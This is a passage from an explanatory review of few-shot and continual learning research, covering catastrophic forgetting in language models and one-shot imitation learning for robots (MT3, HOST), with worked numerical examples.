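| CEC (2021) | 67.8 | 21.1 | 49.1 | 32.2 |
| L2P (2022) | 92.1 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| NC-FSCIL (2023) | 74.0 | 29.3 | 56.1 | 42.0 |
| OrCo (2024) | 58.2 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |

L2P adds trainable inputs to a frozen, pre-trained network. It has the second-best overall average but recognizes none of the new classes. OrCo has the best harmonic mean because it does much better on new classes, although it is the worst of the four on old ones. The pattern is similar on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs with 100 old and 100 new species. NC-FSCIL scored 76% on the old species and 43% on the new ones, while OrCo scored 67% and 49%.

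*Bias Mitigating Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) points out that the harmonic mean also rises when only the old classes improve. If accuracy on the new classes stays at 20%, raising accuracy on the old ones from 60% to 90% lifts the harmonic mean from 30% to 33%. Someone choosing a method therefore needs both accuracies. A biologist looking for a newly arrived species may accept more errors on common animals, while a factory adding a rare type of defect may not want to lose any accuracy on the usual ones.

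### Fewer initial classes and longer sequences

The standard test starts with 60 well-learned classes, which is more than many users have. *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Yin, Na and colleagues, 2026) started with only five classes of CIFAR-100 and added the other 95 in 19 rounds. L2P's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%, while the paper's own method ended at 79%, with a harmonic mean of 84%. This method generates 200 artificial pictures of each class and keeps the 50 it rates most reliable. These pictures help to estimate the averages of new classes, and later they replace the real pictures of old classes, which are no longer available. All the methods used a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so the network had already learned from many more than five classes before the test began.

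Khan and colleagues tested two other changes. In the first, the network trained on 60 classes of miniImageNet and then had to learn 200 bird species, 20 at a time. Methods that froze the network ended with accuracy between 22% and 32%, probably because the network had not been trained to tell similar birds apart. Selective backpropagation ended at 39%, and WaRP, another method that keeps adjusting the network, ended at 36%.

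The second change was a much longer sequence: 600 ImageNet classes, then 80 rounds of five new classes each. After 30 rounds, WaRP and selective backpropagation were nearly tied at 51%. After 80 rounds, WaRP had fallen to 13% and selective backpropagation to 39%. A test with eight rounds would have missed this difference. These scores are again averages over old and new classes, so they don't measure how well either method learned the new ones.

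### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

With language models, forgetting is harder to measure because nobody can list everything a model could do before fine-tuning, so researchers usually test a sample of its old abilities with general benchmarks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used six benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, following instructions and programming. They taught Qwen2.5-3B mathematics, chemistry and software tool use in separate experiments. One group of models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and the other by GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the experiments with a single mathematics problem.

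Training settings affect how much a model forgets, so they trained dozens of versions and compared each method's best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving the old scores nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting for the same improvement. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old scores. When they used supervised fine-tuning to teach chemistry, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all showed the same trade-off.

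Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers. Most tasks have many correct answers. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and makes the good ones more probable, so the model stays close to what it would have written anyway. Supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards the answers in the dataset, which may look very different. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of such a shift:

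D(new‖old) = Σ_y P_new(y) · ln(P_new(y)/P_old(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. In one experiment, a small network was trained to answer any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, it initially gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.2. Rewarding every even answer equally eliminates the odd answers and keeps the even ones in the same proportion, so "4" rises to 0.75 and "0" to 0.25. The divergence is ln 1.25 = 0.22. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" raises that answer to a probability of 1, and the divergence is ln 5 = 1.61. Both methods make the network always answer correctly, but the divergence is about seven times as large with supervised training.

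The network had also learned to recognize clothes, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of this it forgot. A simple curve based on the divergence explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, or 96% with the divergence calculated in the opposite direction, as D(old‖new). For language models, this second version explained 71%. In the small network, changes to the weights explained only 58%, even when scaled by importance as in elastic weight consolidation. The shift in a model's answers therefore seems to predict forgetting better than the change in its important weights. Trainers can measure this shift using only data from the new task.

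Two further experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more for forgetting than the use of rewards. Supervised training made the small network forget even less than reinforcement learning did when the labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to its original predictions. On the chemistry task, a language model that learned only from its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. Training on outside answers caused more forgetting, even when it included wrong answers to avoid. It is still unclear why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, and the experiments don't show whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

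### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but often a person can only provide demonstrations. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use in-context learning to train a model from demonstrations without a reward. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question and a demonstration of a good answer, while another copy, the student, receives only the question and generates its own answer. Training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each next token of the student's answer, and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves as well.

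The student learns from answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher's corrections stay close to the model's usual style. On a set of tasks with software tools, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right command 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

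Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, one after another. The model kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined quickly once training moved on. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the loss of general abilities, using the average score on the same six benchmarks as in *RL's Razor*. When they trained each model on a single skill, self-distillation was the only method that improved the skill without a significant drop in this average. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on all six benchmarks, and extra training to repair the damage only partly restored them.

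The researchers also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its pre-training had ended. Some test questions asked about the facts directly. Others required the model to use the facts but didn't mention the event, such as a question about which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. An answer to a direct question counted as correct only if every detail was right.

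| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| More pre-training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| The right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The result for indirect questions matters more because it shows that the model could use the facts in a new context. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning often failed at this.

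None of this is strictly few-shot learning. The medical training set had about 20,000 examples, and the questions and answers about the disasters were about five times as long as the articles. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It relies on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt, so it worked worse than supervised fine-tuning for a model with three billion weights, but seven points better for one with 14 billion. Students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because they were imitating teachers that had one. Some forgetting remained, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that the method has limits in continual training.

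### Changing only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning limits forgetting by changing very few weights. It uses a transformer with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots. Each slot is a list of trainable numbers, and each token reads only a few slots. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) updates only the slots that a new text uses often and other texts rarely use. It finds them with TF-IDF, a score from document search that multiplies how often the new text reads a slot by the logarithm of how rare that slot is in other texts.

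Suppose the model reads one slot 100 times while processing the new text, and another slot 20 times. Out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, 990 use the first slot and ten use the second. The first slot's score is 100 × ln(1000/990) = 1.0, and the second's is 20 × ln(1000/10) = 92. Training therefore changes the second slot but not the first, because many other texts depend on the first.

After a model learned new facts through full fine-tuning, its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions used to measure forgetting, fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, the score fell by 71%. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11%.

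Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pre-trained models and also finds that the models learn quickly and forget very little. Full fine-tuning learned little in the same tests and severely damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models in both papers mostly learn facts, so it is less clear whether changing a few slots would be enough to learn a skill such as writing proofs.

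### Lessons kept as text

Storing new information in notes and files outside the model avoids catastrophic forgetting, because adding a note changes no weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* calls retrieval currently the natural solution for facts. In the experiment with natural disasters, a model with the right article in its prompt did slightly better than any trained model.

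But in that experiment the model always had the right article. A real system has to search for it, and without the article the original model answered nothing correctly. If the search finds the right article 90% of the time, accuracy on the direct questions drops from 91% to about 82%, below the 89% from self-distillation. To match self-distillation, the search would have to succeed about 98% of the time. Searching is harder for indirect questions, because a question about humanitarian aid may not mention an earthquake. A skill that takes practice is also hard to write down as a note.

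In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues described deployed AI systems as static, meaning that they can use retrieval and prompts but don't update their weights to learn from experience. As far as is publicly known, this was still true of the leading language models in late 2026. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergy reads a saved note, and a coding agent that follows a project's rules reads them from a file. The weights change when the developer releases a new version.

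Fixed weights also make a system easier to check, since the developer can test one version before millions of people use it. If a model updated its weights after every conversation, its copies would soon differ, and the developer would learn less and less about them by testing the original.

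## A robot taught a thousand tasks from one demonstration each

A robot can store a skill outside its neural network, as a recording of the movement. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm 1,000 household tasks this way, such as picking up a kettle or putting toast in a toaster, from one demonstration each. The more common method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation and usually needs far more demonstrations. Google's RT-1 trained on about 130,000 demonstrations of 744 tasks, or about 175 per task, and difficult tasks for two arms may need about 8,000 each.

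### How small errors add up

Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning, which assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from the same source. A robot breaks this assumption, because its actions determine what it sees next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera shows a view that no demonstration contains. The next action is more likely to be wrong, and the gripper drifts further.

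Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the expected cost of the whole task, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy, π* is the demonstrator's, and T is the number of steps. ε is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator encountered. One factor of T is there because the policy can make a mistake at any step, and the other because a mistake can spoil the steps after it.

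Suppose a robot goes off course with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers. On average, it spends 0.5 steps off course in a ten-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many steps off course. If the robot recovered immediately after every mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 1.

Ross and Bagnell, with Gordon, later proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot tries the task itself, a person labels each situation it gets into with the action they would have taken, and the network is retrained on all the data so far. The robot learns from this how to recover from its own mistakes. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator can easily correct a mistake, u is small. If the mistake can't be undone, as when the robot drops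 an egg, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost again grows with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a proof that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can ask the demonstrator for help. DAgger also needs a person to keep labelling, which would take a long time for 1,000 tasks.

### Picking up a kettle in four steps

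Dreczkowski and colleagues reduced what the robot has to learn by splitting each task into two phases. In the alignment phase, the gripper can take any path to a good starting position near the object. In the interaction phase, it handles the object, and the exact motion matters. The demonstrator puts the gripper in the starting position and records only the interaction. The system, MT3 (Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer), calculates the alignment and replays the recorded interaction.

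If someone asks MT3 to pick up a kettle, it takes the phrase "pick up kettle" from the command and finds the stored demonstrations of that skill. The collection of 1,000 tasks contains eight, each with a different kettle. Pre-trained vision software then finds the kettle in the picture from the robot's depth camera and keeps only the points on its surface. A network turns these points into an embedding that reflects the kettle's shape and the way it is facing, and MT3 chooses the demonstration with the most similar embedding.

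MT3 then estimates the kettle's pose (its position and orientation). A second network compares the points with those from the demonstration to estimate how far the kettle has moved and turned. A standard geometric procedure refines this estimate by shifting one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible.

The third step moves the gripper to

E_test = Δ · E_demo

where E_demo is the gripper's pose at the start of the recording and Δ is the estimated movement of the kettle. If the recording began with the gripper 20 cm in front of the kettle, and the kettle has since turned 30 degrees anticlockwise, the gripper has to start 17.3 cm in front of it and 10 cm to the right. Motion-planning software finds a path there.

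In the last step, MT3 replays the recorded motion and closes the gripper at the same point as in the demonstration. It stores the motion relative to the gripper, so the movement turns with the kettle. It uses the same motion for the new kettle as for the old one, which works because people grasp most kettles in much the same way.

The demonstration supplies the motion, but much of the rest comes from simulation. Edward Johns, who directs the team's lab at Imperial College London, told the podcast host John Koetsier in *Teaching robots like humans* that the software had practised approaching random simulated objects from many starting positions. The researchers also built in the assumption that a motion carries over from one object to a similar one. To teach MT3 another task, a person adds one picture and one list of gripper positions to the store. As with written notes, this causes no catastrophic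 forgetting.

### Three demonstrations against fifty

To find out which parts of the design help, Dreczkowski and colleagues ran 3,450 trials on a real robot with 70 objects. They built two versions of each phase, one using retrieval and one using behavioural cloning, and tested all four combinations, including MT3, which uses retrieval for both phases. They compared these with a single network that learned whole tasks by behavioural cloning. In each trial, they placed the object in a random position and turned it by up to 180 degrees.

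In the first experiment, the methods learned 12 tasks from one to 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers also tested them on eight tasks with new objects. MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed every rival with 50, on both the taught and new tasks. Splitting the task also helped without retrieval, since two cloned networks, one for each phase, did better than a single one of the same design. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the split methods needed about a tenth as much data as the single network.

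Each success rate came from only 36 trials on taught tasks or 24 on new ones. A method that succeeds in 18 of 24 trials could have a true success rate from about 55% to 88%, so the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain. MT3's lead is more convincing because it held at every amount of data tested.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of retrieval. MT3's pose estimator had already been trained on many simulated objects, whereas the cloned networks had to learn from the demonstrations how an object's position should affect the movement. The researchers gave these networks 1,000 simulated approach paths per demonstration, but these added no new objects. The experiment also didn't compare MT3 with a large robot model pre-trained on thousands of other recordings.

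The single cloned network gained more from additional data. The split methods improved quickly up to ten demonstrations per task and levelled off near 50, while the single network improved fastest between ten and 50. In the second experiment, the researchers spread 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. The single network did better when the demonstrations covered more tasks, and with 50 tasks it did about as well as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks.

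When the recordings covered more objects, with fewer recordings of each, MT3 did better on new objects because the collection was more likely to contain a similar one. It did worse on the taught objects because it more often had to choose between a recording of the right object facing the wrong way and one of a different object facing the right way. MT3 follows one recording at a time and can't combine two or find a motion in between. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single network to overtake it eventually, at a point that depends on the number of tasks and how similar they are.

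### The test with a thousand tasks

For the large test, Johns's students recorded 1,000 demonstrations in 17 hours, about one a minute, using 402 objects. A task here means a skill with a particular object, so putting ten different plates into a microwave counts as ten tasks. The demonstrations cover 534 distinct skills, and 187 of the tasks consist of placing one object in, on or next to another.

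The robot attempted each task twice, under varied lighting and with five to 20 other objects in view. The researchers turned the target object by up to 45 degrees, a much smaller range than in the controlled trials. MT3 succeeded in 1,565 of 2,000 trials, or 78.25%. It also attempted 100 tasks with new objects twice each, and succeeded in 136 of 200 trials, or 68%. Two trials are too few to judge performance on any single task, but the averages cover many tasks. The new tasks used the same broad types of movement as the taught ones. MT3 works by replaying demonstrated movements, so it can't perform a type of movement that nobody has demonstrated.

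Every task was a single interaction. If the robot had to hold a tool or other object, MT3 assumed that the object sat in the gripper exactly as it had in the demonstration. Longer jobs require several skills in a row. In a small experiment, Dreczkowski and colleagues gave Grok 3, a language model from xAI, a list of the taught skills and asked it to plan such jobs. It correctly broke "make me some toast and plate it" into three skills, but its plan for a cocktail included pouring from a measuring cup that the robot hadn't picked up. Even with a good plan, if each skill succeeds 78.25% of the time and failures are independent, a robot completes three in a row only 48% of the time.

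### Why the robot failed

MT3 succeeded in more than 80% of trials on tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping, stirring, placing and grasping. Some otherwise easy tasks failed because of a small but important detail. A kettle's spout is small compared with its body, and the pose estimator relies mainly on overall shape, so it sometimes got the kettle's orientation wrong by 180 degrees, which sends the gripper to the opposite side. Similarly, MT3 could line up a new cash register with the one in the demonstration but miss the card slot.

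Putting a plug into a socket requires millimetre accuracy. If the gripper starts 20 cm from the object, an error of one degree in the estimated orientation puts the gripper 3.5 mm off target. That hardly matters when grasping a kettle handle but is too much when inserting a plug. Johns says current methods are precise to about half a centimetre.

Fabrics and other soft objects caused a different problem, because their behaviour depends on properties that a camera can't measure. To put a book into a backpack, the robot had to use the book to lift the backpack's flap. Two backpacks can look alike but have flaps of different stiffness, so a motion that lifts one flap may not lift the other.

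Once the replay begins, MT3 no longer uses the camera to adjust its motion, so it can't correct any of these errors. Ignoring the camera does prevent the compounding errors of a cloned policy, since a slightly unfamiliar view can't lead to a worse action. But an error in the starting position persists to the end, and if a piece of cloth slips, the gripper continues the same motion.

An expert reviewed the failures on taught tasks and assigned causes to them. The table gives each cause's published share of the failures and the number of failed trials that share implies.

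| Cause | Share of failures | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pose estimate | 23.9% | 104 |
| Wrong demonstration retrieved | 22.3% | 97 |
| Object not separated correctly from its surroundings | 19.5% | 85 |
| Other, mostly a held object sitting differently in the gripper | 29% | 126 |
| Unaccounted for | 5.3% | 23 |

The last row is there because the published shares add up to only 94.7%. Dreczkowski and colleagues describe the 29% as the remaining failures, but the first three causes leave 34.3% of failures. Either one of the figures is wrong or about 23 failures have no stated cause. Their public dataset, *1000 Robot Manipulation Tasks*, doesn't show which, because it contains most but not all of the trials and records only whether each one succeeded. The researchers also call retrieval the main problem, although pose estimation has a slightly larger share.

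### Checking the match before the robot moves

It is hard to tell why a cloned network chose an action. With MT3, a person can see which demonstration it retrieved and view the points from the old and new objects overlaid. If the kettle is back to front, the spouts don't line up, and the person can stop the robot before it moves.

This could prevent many failures, because the first three causes in the table account for 286 of the 435 failed trials and all three occur before the replay starts. If a person caught all 286 and never stopped a good attempt, the robot would carry out the other 1,714 of the 2,000 trials and succeed in 91% of them. In the 286 it didn't carry out, the robot could ask for help or a new demonstration.

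People would probably catch fewer than that, though Dreczkowski and colleagues report no test of this. A person can easily see that a kettle is reversed, but not that a plug is three millimetres out of position. Checking also takes someone's time before every movement, which may be acceptable for a heavy or dangerous job but not for clearing a table. Even a correct match doesn't show how stiff a backpack is or whether a spoon will slip in the gripper.

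Dreczkowski and colleagues also point out that the robot never departs from the demonstrated motion. This makes it more predictable, but the motion is safe only in the right place. They didn't test scenes where an obstacle blocks that motion, but they expect the robot would probably hit the obstacle.

Johns thinks that developers should establish safety through testing, because requiring proof would keep robots out of many places where they could be useful. He notes that nobody proves a taxi driver is safe before getting into the car. By that standard, MT3's 78% success rate is good evidence that the method works on many kinds of tasks, but is too low for tasks where a failure could injure someone.

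### Correcting the motion along the way

Newer systems keep using the camera while the robot handles the object. *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026) presents one for a robotic hand that has to keep hold of one object while handling another. Like MT3, the system retrieves a recorded skill, aligns it with the object and executes it, but it also tracks the object's estimated position and how uncertain that estimate is.

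*ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) combines one demonstration with practice. At each step, the program finds the part of the demonstration that best matches the robot's latest camera images. At first the robot copies the recorded actions from that part, and the program saves the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, giving a higher reward the more closely the robot's recent images match the demonstration. The table shows average success rates for three tasks on a real robot: reaching a target, inserting an object and opening something.

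| Method | Target in the same place | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Cloning and practice, without retrieval | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Cloning from attempts guided by retrieval | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| Full method | 96.7% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from retrieval. The final gain from 68.3% to 80.0% could be due to chance (p = 0.144). Each task also took up to an hour of practice, so teaching 1,000 tasks this way could take 1,000 hours instead of MT3's 17.

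Another approach, in-context learning, requires no practice on the new task. Developers train one network on many tasks, and a user then gives it a demonstration of the new one as input. *SynthICL* (2026) trains its network entirely on synthetic data, and the network chooses its actions from one demonstration and the current camera images. *Instant-Fold* (2026), from the same lab as MT3, applies the idea to folding soft objects, one of MT3's weaknesses. In *ContextFlow* (September 2026), such a network matched large robot models on unfamiliar task set-ups without any fine-tuning, although the large models had been fine-tuned for each task. The study's real-robot data consisted of 1,318 demonstrations of 25 task set-ups, some of which required two arms.

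These networks can respond when an object moves, but they again generate each action, so errors can compound and a person can no longer check the whole motion in advance. Johns accepts that nobody fully controls what such a network will predict, but he thinks it is enough to control the demonstration and the training data and to test thoroughly.

Some companies rely on much more data. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes a model from the company Generalist that can improvise new movements when something disrupts its work. Generalist had used the previous version to show that performance improves with more pre-training data and computation. This fits the finding in the controlled trials that cloning gains more from added data. Johns defends learning from one demonstration by arguing that a robot's owner will eventually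 want it to do something the manufacturer never trained it to do, and that the manufacturer won't spend a month training it for one customer.

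## A robot that follows one video of a person

The easiest way for an owner to teach a robot would be to do the task by hand in front of a camera. MT3 can't learn from a video of a person, because it replays a recorded motion of the robot's own gripper. A network that takes a demonstration as input and generates its own actions could in principle do so, but the first such networks learned from demonstrations by another robot.

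### One demonstration as input

Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network gets the whole first demonstration and one moment from the second, and predicts the action at that moment. Objects start in different places in the two demonstrations, so copying the first one's movements doesn't work. After training on many tasks, the network can perform a new task from one demonstration without any change to its weights.

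In each task, a simulated robot arm had to stack two to ten blocks in a given layout. A scripted program supplied 1,000 demonstrations for each of 140 layouts, and the network was tested on 43 others. It succeeded in 95.9% of trials on new layouts that took two stacking moves, but in only 24% on those that took eight. The scripted program succeeded in 95.8% and 29%, so the network did nearly as well as the program it learned from.

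Most failures came from handling the blocks. In tasks with eight moves, 58% of runs ended in an accident that the robot couldn't undo, such as a block falling off the table, and about 1% ended with a wrong layout. In tasks with five moves, the network succeeded 65.9% of the time when given the full demonstration and 51.9% when given only a view of the finished towers, perhaps because the demonstration also shows which block to stack first.

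### What a video of a person leaves out

Duan and colleagues gave their network the exact coordinates of every block. A video contains only pixels and shows a hand instead of a gripper, often from a different angle and at a different speed. It also doesn't record the commands that would make a robot's arm move the same way. Yu and Finn explain in *One-shot imitation from watching videos* (2018) that tracking the hand and having the robot copy its motion isn't enough, because success depends on what the motion does to the objects.

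Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, adapted MAML to this problem. Without the correct actions, MAML's inner loop has no error to reduce, so they trained a second network to supply one:

φ = θ − α∇L_ψ(θ, video)

As before, θ stands for the starting weights and α for the step size, and φ stands for the adjusted weights. L_ψ is the learned error function, with weights ψ. The outer loop tests the adjusted policy on a robot demonstration of the same task, where the correct actions are known, and improves both θ and ψ. L_ψ doesn't receive the person's actions as input, but it learns to adjust the policy so that the policy responds to the right object.

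With one video for each new object, a real robot successfully placed objects in 93.8% of trials, pushed them in 88.9%, and picked them up and placed them in 80%. A network like Duan's scored 33.3%, 33.3% and 5.6% on the same tasks. Training took about 2,900 robot demonstrations and as many human ones. The robot could handle new objects but had not learned entirely new motions.

### Matching the video to the robot

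*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for performing skills absent from its training data. It attributes the weakness of earlier methods partly to timing. These methods usually train a network to predict the robot's actions over a fixed interval, whatever happens in the video during that time, so the network can treat the video as background.

Suppose the person in the video opens a drawer in four seconds and spends the first second reaching for the handle. The robot takes 12 seconds and spends the first six reaching. Halfway through its attempt, the robot is just touching the handle, but halfway through the video, the drawer is already a third open. Matching the two by the fraction of time elapsed therefore pairs the wrong moments.

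HOST matches them by progress. An alignment network turns every frame of both recordings into an embedding and finds the matching with the lowest total cost that keeps the frames in order. If c(i, j) is the cost of pairing video frame i with robot frame j, the lowest cost of a matching that ends with this pair is

R(i, j) = c(i, j) + min(R(i−1, j−1), R(i−1, j), R(i, j−1))

Each of the three options advances both recordings or only one, so one recording can pause while the other catches up. HOST uses a smooth version of the minimum so the network can learn by gradient descent. Training requires no labeled frames, only that a frame matched to the other recording and back again returns to where it started. Measured against reference points marked by people, the average error was 0.6% of the task, compared with 7.9% for matching by time alone.

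The matching then determines what HOST learns to predict. In the drawer example, the person opens the drawer by a third in the next second of the video, and the robot takes two seconds to do the same. HOST is therefore trained to predict those two seconds of the robot's movement. The table shows how success on new tasks rose as Chen and colleagues added each part.

| Video given to the network | What it learns to predict | Success rate |
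|---|---|---|
| The whole video | The robot's next steps over a fixed interval | 0.21 |
| A section chosen by the clock | The same | 0.29 |
| A section chosen by progress | The same | 0.45 |
| A section chosen by progress | The robot's steps that match the next part of the video | 0.62 |

### Predicting the view before the action

HOST no longer uses the alignment network when it carries out a task. It first estimates how far the robot has got through the current section of the video, with an average error of 1.3% on new tasks. It then generates the images that the robot's three cameras should record next and works out 32 small arm movements that would produce them. After the robot makes all 32 movements, HOST repeats the process with new camera images and a later section of the video.

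The middle step turns a picture of a person's hand into a picture of the robot's gripper, which makes the actions easier to derive. A version that went straight from video to action succeeded 34% of the time. Estimating the robot's progress first raised this to 43%, and predicting images alongside the actions raised it to 55%. Deriving the actions from the predicted images raised it to 62%.

### Twenty-nine seconds against four hours

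Chen and colleagues tested HOST on 50 new tasks, with 20 trials each and the objects in random positions. On the tasks they used to compare methods, HOST averaged 62%. The best other method given the same video reached 19%, and the best given only a written instruction reached 17%. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate for any single task.

The researchers also fine-tuned three other models on demonstrations of each new task, which an operator recorded by controlling the robot. With 50 demonstrations per task, the best of them, Wall-OSS, reached 56%, only six points below HOST, and the models were still improving with more demonstrations. But recording and fine-tuning took at least four hours per task, while acquiring a skill with HOST took 29 seconds on average, essentially the time needed to record the video.

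Those 29 seconds don't include the earlier training, which used 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, about 845 per task, and 5,847 videos of people. HOST first learned from pairs of robot recordings, much as Duan's network did, and then from human videos paired with robot recordings. Without the first stage, it performed poorly. Its main network also started from Wan2.2, a video generator with five billion weights, which had presumably already learned much about how objects move.

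The other methods had trained on the same robot recordings, so HOST's extra data in the comparison was the human videos. HOST needs one video per new task instead of 50 demonstrations, so it would need fewer recordings overall after about 120 new tasks. It would probably save labour sooner than that, because filming a person is easier than operating a robot.

HOST also worked fairly well when conditions changed. Its success rate fell by one point under different lighting, four with unfamiliar objects, six in a different scene and nine when a person moved an object during the task. MT3 couldn't have adjusted to that last change.

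### What fine-tuning did to the old skills

Chen and colleagues tested each comparison model on seven tasks from the training data, before and after it learned a new task from 50 demonstrations. Wall-OSS kept 43% of its earlier success rate, a version of HOST's network that takes only written instructions kept 22%, and π0.5, a widely used robot model, kept 20%. HOST keeps its weights fixed and stores each new skill as a video, so its results on the old tasks before and after learning a new one differed only by chance.

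Other experiments confirm that the loss can be severe. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a model's success rate on earlier tasks in simulation fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after it was trained only on new ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues taught π0.5 five tasks in a row on a real robot. Its average score at the end was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for separate models trained on one task each.

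However, mixing old demonstrations into the new training raised that score to 97.2, and keeping 2% of them was enough to prevent nearly all the forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results in simulation, where elastic weight consolidation hardly helped. Brief fine-tuning also restored skills that seemed lost, so the knowledge had partly survived. HOST's comparison therefore shows the effect of fine-tuning on the new task alone. A developer who has kept some old data can avoid most of the damage but still has to put in the hours of work.

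When a task comes up again, HOST looks for the right stored video by comparing the written instruction and the current scene with those of each stored video. If none is similar enough, it requests a new one. Chen and colleagues expect this matching to become less reliable as the collection grows and more tasks look alike.

### Following the video or guessing the task

A robot that sees bread next to a basket can guess what to do without watching anyone. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entangle*, tested how much this matters by training one version of their system with videos of people and one without. In simulation, the version without videos put the bread in the basket 92.7% of the time, slightly more often than the version with them. When the task was to stack three blocks, the version without videos succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the version with them. A high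 score on a task with an obvious goal is therefore weak evidence that a robot can learn from a demonstration.

To reduce guessing, Xiang and colleagues train the network to predict actions closer to the recording that matches the video than to other recordings of the same task. The network then has to identify not just the task but also which way of doing it the video shows. On a real robot, the system averaged 83.5 out of 100 on six new tasks, and 64.7 without this training. Scores fell most for steering around an obstacle by a given route and using a computer mouse. These scores give credit for partly completed tasks, so they aren't comparable with HOST's success rates.

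Entangle also needs few people to act out tasks for its training data. About three quarters of its 21,300 video pairs consist of an existing robot recording and a copy in which a video generator replaced the robot's arms with human ones. Each copy keeps the timing of the original, so the two match frame by frame.

One risk of following the video closely is that the robot may carry on with a task after the object it needs has gone. When Xiang and colleagues showed the robot a person passing a pen from one hand to the other and then cleared the table, it went through the same motions with nothing in its grippers. They present this as evidence that the system follows the demonstration.

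General-purpose models can now do some of this too. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot after receiving one video of a person. It picked up a towel in two of three attempts and a notebook in two of three, but the towel took an average of 19 minutes and the notebook 16.

### How far to trust HOST's results

Chen and colleagues tested HOST on only one kind of robot, a pair of six-jointed arms with simple grippers. A robot with a different body would probably need its own training pairs. A video also doesn't show how hard a person grips or presses, which matters for delicate work. Chen and colleagues suggest demonstrators could wear gloves with touch sensors, but then an ordinary video wouldn't be enough.

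HOST's 43-point lead over other video-based methods may overstate its advantage. Chen and colleagues rebuilt both of those methods around HOST's own network, in one case because the original code wasn't public. This keeps the comparison controlled, but the original developers might have got better results from their own systems. Seven of the 12 authors list the company X Square Robot as an affiliation, so they have an interest in HOST doing well.

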